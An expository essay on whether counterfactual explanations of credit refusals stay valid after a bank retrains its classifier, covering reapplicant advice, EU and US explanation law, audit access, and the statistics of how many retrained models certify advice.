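A counterfactual can be true of h and still mislead the person who receives it. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that a counterfactual search favours whatever is easiest to change. If a refusal depended mostly on something the applicant can't change, a true counterfactual may not mention it, and the applicant may wrongly conclude that the outcome was under their control.

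### Advising someone who will reapply

For advice, the objection works only if the bank still uses h when the applicant returns. Suppose the bank replaces h in the meantime with probability q, and the replacement is a fresh draw from the same learning algorithm. An applicant who follows the advice exactly then gets approval with probability

(1 − q) + q · R(x')

With R(x') at 0.4, this is 0.7 if the bank has an even chance of retraining and 0.4 if it is certain to retrain. The objection assumes that q is zero, but Barocas and colleagues note that lenders routinely retrain credit models, for instance after a recession. Borrowers may even cause the retraining if enough of them follow earlier explanations to change the data. In both cases the new data come from a changed population, so an estimate of R(x') based on the old population may be too optimistic.

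Mishra and colleagues, most of whom worked at J.P. Morgan, mention mistrust and legal liability as possible consequences when an applicant makes the changes an explanation suggested and the updated model still rejects the application. One remedy is to make the explanation legally binding, so that an applicant who makes the recommended changes gets the loan even if the model has since changed. Barocas and colleagues attribute this proposal to Wachter and colleagues.

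A binding promise would make R(x') matter to the bank instead of the applicant, because the bank would have to honour advice that its new model rejects. The bank would then have a financial reason to test its advice on retrained models and add a margin. But a bank that had advised people to reach 0.40 because of a wrong label would have to lend to bad risks, which could be costly. An expiry date would limit this cost and give applicants a clear deadline.

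Without such a commitment, a counterfactual means only that today's classifier would approve one exact combination of facts, including all the facts the explanation leaves out. Barocas and colleagues describe an applicant who takes a better-paid job to raise their income and thereby shortens their length of employment, which the lender also counts. The same classifier may refuse them again. A model might also favour people with two to four years in their job and reject those with five or more, so someone who goes past the recommended value can lose the approval. Lenders also set interest rates, so an applicant who follows the advice may be offered only a loan they would not accept.

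None of these failures involves retraining, so a high R(x') doesn't protect against them. An applicant would benefit from asking which other facts must stay the same, what interest rate they would get by following the advice, and until what date the lender will honour it.

### Judging the developer's procedure

The objection is irrelevant when someone wants to know whether the bank trains its classifiers well, because that depends on the learning algorithm L rather than on h.

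Cooper, Frankle and De Sa (2022), in *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code*, find the same gap in legal scholarship, which tends to discuss individual outcomes and overall error rates. They recommend also looking at the distribution of outcomes that training could have produced. In their example, a developer trains many models on different subsets of the data and uses each one to predict two people's credit scores. The two distributions of scores overlap, and some models may give the two people clearly different scores while others give them scores too close to distinguish. Nobody can say which models are right because there is no true credit score to compare them with. R(x') applies the same idea to the advice.

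Agreement between training runs is not enough to show that a procedure is sound. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, argue that regulators should ask whether the evidence justifies the claim behind a decision, and that accurate predictions can't settle this. For example, arrest records reflect policing as well as offending, so a classifier trained on them could give the same counterfactual after every retraining and still not measure how dangerous anyone is. If two explanations fit all the recorded data equally well, neither collecting more records of the same kind nor retraining on them can show which is correct.

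Mukundan and colleagues propose that institutions state each claim they rely on, the evidence for it, the limits of its use and what will happen if the evidence fails. The institution might then have to use the claim more narrowly. For example, a bank could be allowed to use a counterfactual with a low R(x') to explain a refusal, but not to advise the applicant on how to reapply.

### What the law requires

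European and American law both give people some right to an explanation. The main European ruling is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment rated her a poor risk. The court held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people in her position to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this duty.

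The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell a person the extent to which a change in their data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. But the judgment does not mention retraining, and the words "actually applied" suggest that the Court meant the system that made the decision. Even the expert whom the Austrian court appointed, who wanted the company to disclose far more, held the system fixed. The expert asked for a list of scores from the six months before and after the woman's own, all calculated with the same rule.

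The Court also said that the main purpose of this right is to let people express their views on an automated decision and contest it. One could argue, though the Court did not consider this, that people cannot properly contest a refusal without knowing that a model from another training run might well have approved them.

Article 86 of the European Union's *EU AI Act* adds a right to an explanation of decisions that rely on certain high-risk AI systems. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the organisation using the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of "the decision taken". According to Agent Liability EU's guide *EU AI Act Article 86*, the right also covers decisions in which a human took part, whereas the GDPR's rules on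 automated decisions cover only fully automated ones.

It is doubtful whether a refused borrower can use Article 86 in December 2026. *Article 113, EU AI Act* (2024) set a general starting date of 2 August 2026. The European Union's July 2026 amendment to the Act did not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions, but it postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify these systems as high-risk. The National Law Review names credit assessment among the uses affected.

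The amended Act also exempts most systems already in use by that date unless their design later changes significantly, so a bank's current loan classifier may remain outside Article 86 for years. The article that creates the exemption does not settle whether retraining an old system every month counts as changing its design.

In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders to give refused applicants the principal reasons for the refusal. Under the official interpretation by the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, these reasons must describe factors the lender "actually considered or scored", but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Barocas and colleagues point out that a notice may list "length of residence" without stating that the applicant's was too short.

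The same interpretation suggests two ways to find the principal reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. Neither method identifies the change that would reverse the decision, so the notice need not contain a counterfactual. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) gave guidance on these notices for credit decisions that rely on complex algorithms, but the agency withdrew it in May 2025. The withdrawal did not change the regulation.

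The GDPR ruling, Article 86 and Regulation B all concern decisions already made, and none addresses whether an explanation must still hold after the model is retrained. A lender could probably comply with all three and still give applicants advice that won't get them approved by its next classifier. Applicants who want more than an accurate explanation of the refusal would need a contract, a new rule or a voluntary promise from the lender.

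### What auditors can check

An auditor's conclusions depend on how much access the developer gives them.

| Access | What the auditor can check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Whether the classifier approves x' and points near it; whether similar applicants get similar advice; whether the search missed a nearer approval | Whether past cases support the advice; R(x') |
| The model and its training data | Also whether correctly classified cases lie near x', how many there are, and whether their labels look right | R(x'), for most kinds of classifier |
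| The ability to retrain | Also R(x') for each kind of change the auditor makes, and whether new counterfactuals change the same features | The effect of changes nobody tried; errors that every run repeats |

Random forests are an exception to the second row, because the trees' votes at x' show roughly how a forest retrained on the same data would decide. If the bank's system reports the share of trees that approve an applicant, an auditor could estimate this with queries alone.

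To retrain other classifiers, an auditor needs the developer's code, settings and software as well as the training data. An auditor who has only the data can train a classifier of their own design, but the results will reflect the auditor's learning algorithm instead of the bank's.

Reusing the developer's random seed may not reproduce the deployed classifier either. Cooper and colleagues explain that PyTorch, a popular library for training neural networks, saves time by choosing how to run code during execution. The same code and data can therefore produce different models. PyTorch has a mode that removes this variation where possible, but it can make training much slower. An auditor who repeats a run with the same seed and gets different advice should report the difference, because it is a finding about the procedure.

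Public authorities can demand more information than outside researchers can. The GDPR lets data protection authorities obtain all the information they need for their tasks. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice held that a company that claims trade secrecy must still show the information to the authority or a court, which then decides how much the person concerned may see.

The amended AI Act allows the EU's AI Office to order access to AI systems, appoint independent auditors and make companies keep relevant data. But these powers mainly cover systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose AI model and systems within very large online platforms, so they would not usually cover an ordinary bank's loan classifier. The list also does not mention retraining.

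Researchers without official powers may struggle to get even query access. Barocas and colleagues warn that a large and varied set of counterfactuals can eventually reveal the whole model, so lenders have a commercial reason to limit queries.

Auditors should also choose their own test applicants and keep the choice private until the model is final. Otherwise, a developer's training choices can make explanations look better for those applicants than they are for others. Mishra and colleagues raise a related risk for audits in finance.

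### How many retrained models are enough

Suppose an auditor retrains a classifier n times and every new model approves the advice. If the true invalidation rate is v, the chance of this happening is (1 − v)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of v at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

v = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 25 models, the bound is about 11 per cent. Kostrzewa and Zięba built 25 networks for each kind of change to each base network, so a counterfactual with a perfect record in such a test could still have a failure rate of about one in nine. An auditor needs 59 approvals out of 59 to bring the bound down to 5 per cent, and 299 out of 299 to bring it down to 1 per cent.

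If only 58 of the 59 models approve the advice, the bound rises to about 7.8 per cent, and the auditor would need 92 approvals out of 93 to bring it back to 5 per cent.

Exposing bad advice takes far fewer retraining runs than certifying good advice. If R(x') is 0.4, the chance that five retrained models all approve the advice is only 1 per cent. An auditor with a small budget could therefore start with five runs and continue only for advice that all five models approve.

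The calculation applies to one counterfactual, chosen before the auditor saw any results. Suppose 200 applicants each have advice with an invalidation rate of 10 per cent. All 25 models will approve the advice for about 14 of them by luck. If a bank published only those 14 cases, its advice would appear very reliable.

Testing more applicants doesn't make up for a small number of models. With 25 models and 1,000 applicants, the auditor has 25,000 decisions but only 25 draws from the learning algorithm. If one training run in 20 produces a classifier that would reject nearly all applicants who followed the old advice, the auditor has a 28 per cent chance of getting no such classifier among the 25. The average over the 1,000 applicants would then look excellent and show no sign of the problem.

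The formula also requires the models to be independent draws from the procedure the bank will use. The auditor must leave out the deployed classifier and any models that the search used to choose x'. If the bank plans to retrain on next year's applicants, 59 runs with new seeds on this year's data don't measure how often x' would remain valid after that retraining.

### What a robustness claim should state

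Since "robust" can refer to so many different tests, a developer who makes the claim should report at least the following:

- **What varied:** the applicant's data, the random seed, the training sample, the settings or the type of classifier.
- **What stayed fixed:** in particular, whether the test used only the deployed classifier and whether the retrained models shared its data or starting weights.
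- **The number of runs:** how many separately trained models took part, and whether the search had used any of them.
- **Coverage:** how many applicants received any advice, and how much of it the deployed classifier approved, as in Kostrzewa and Zięba's benchmark.
- **Distance:** how much the advice asks people to change, in stated units, compared with the nearest counterfactual.

For example, a bank might report that it retrained its classifier 59 times on bootstrap samples with new seeds, keeping the features and settings fixed, and used none of these models to choose the advice. Its method found advice for 184 of 200 refused applicants, and the deployed classifier approved all of it. All 59 new models approved the advice for 150 of the 184, and the advice was on average 1.4 times as far from the applicant as the nearest counterfactual.

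An applicant could see from these figures that 16 people received no advice and that the advice for another 34 failed under at least one new model. A bank that reports only that its explanations are robust may have tested them with nothing more than input perturbations.
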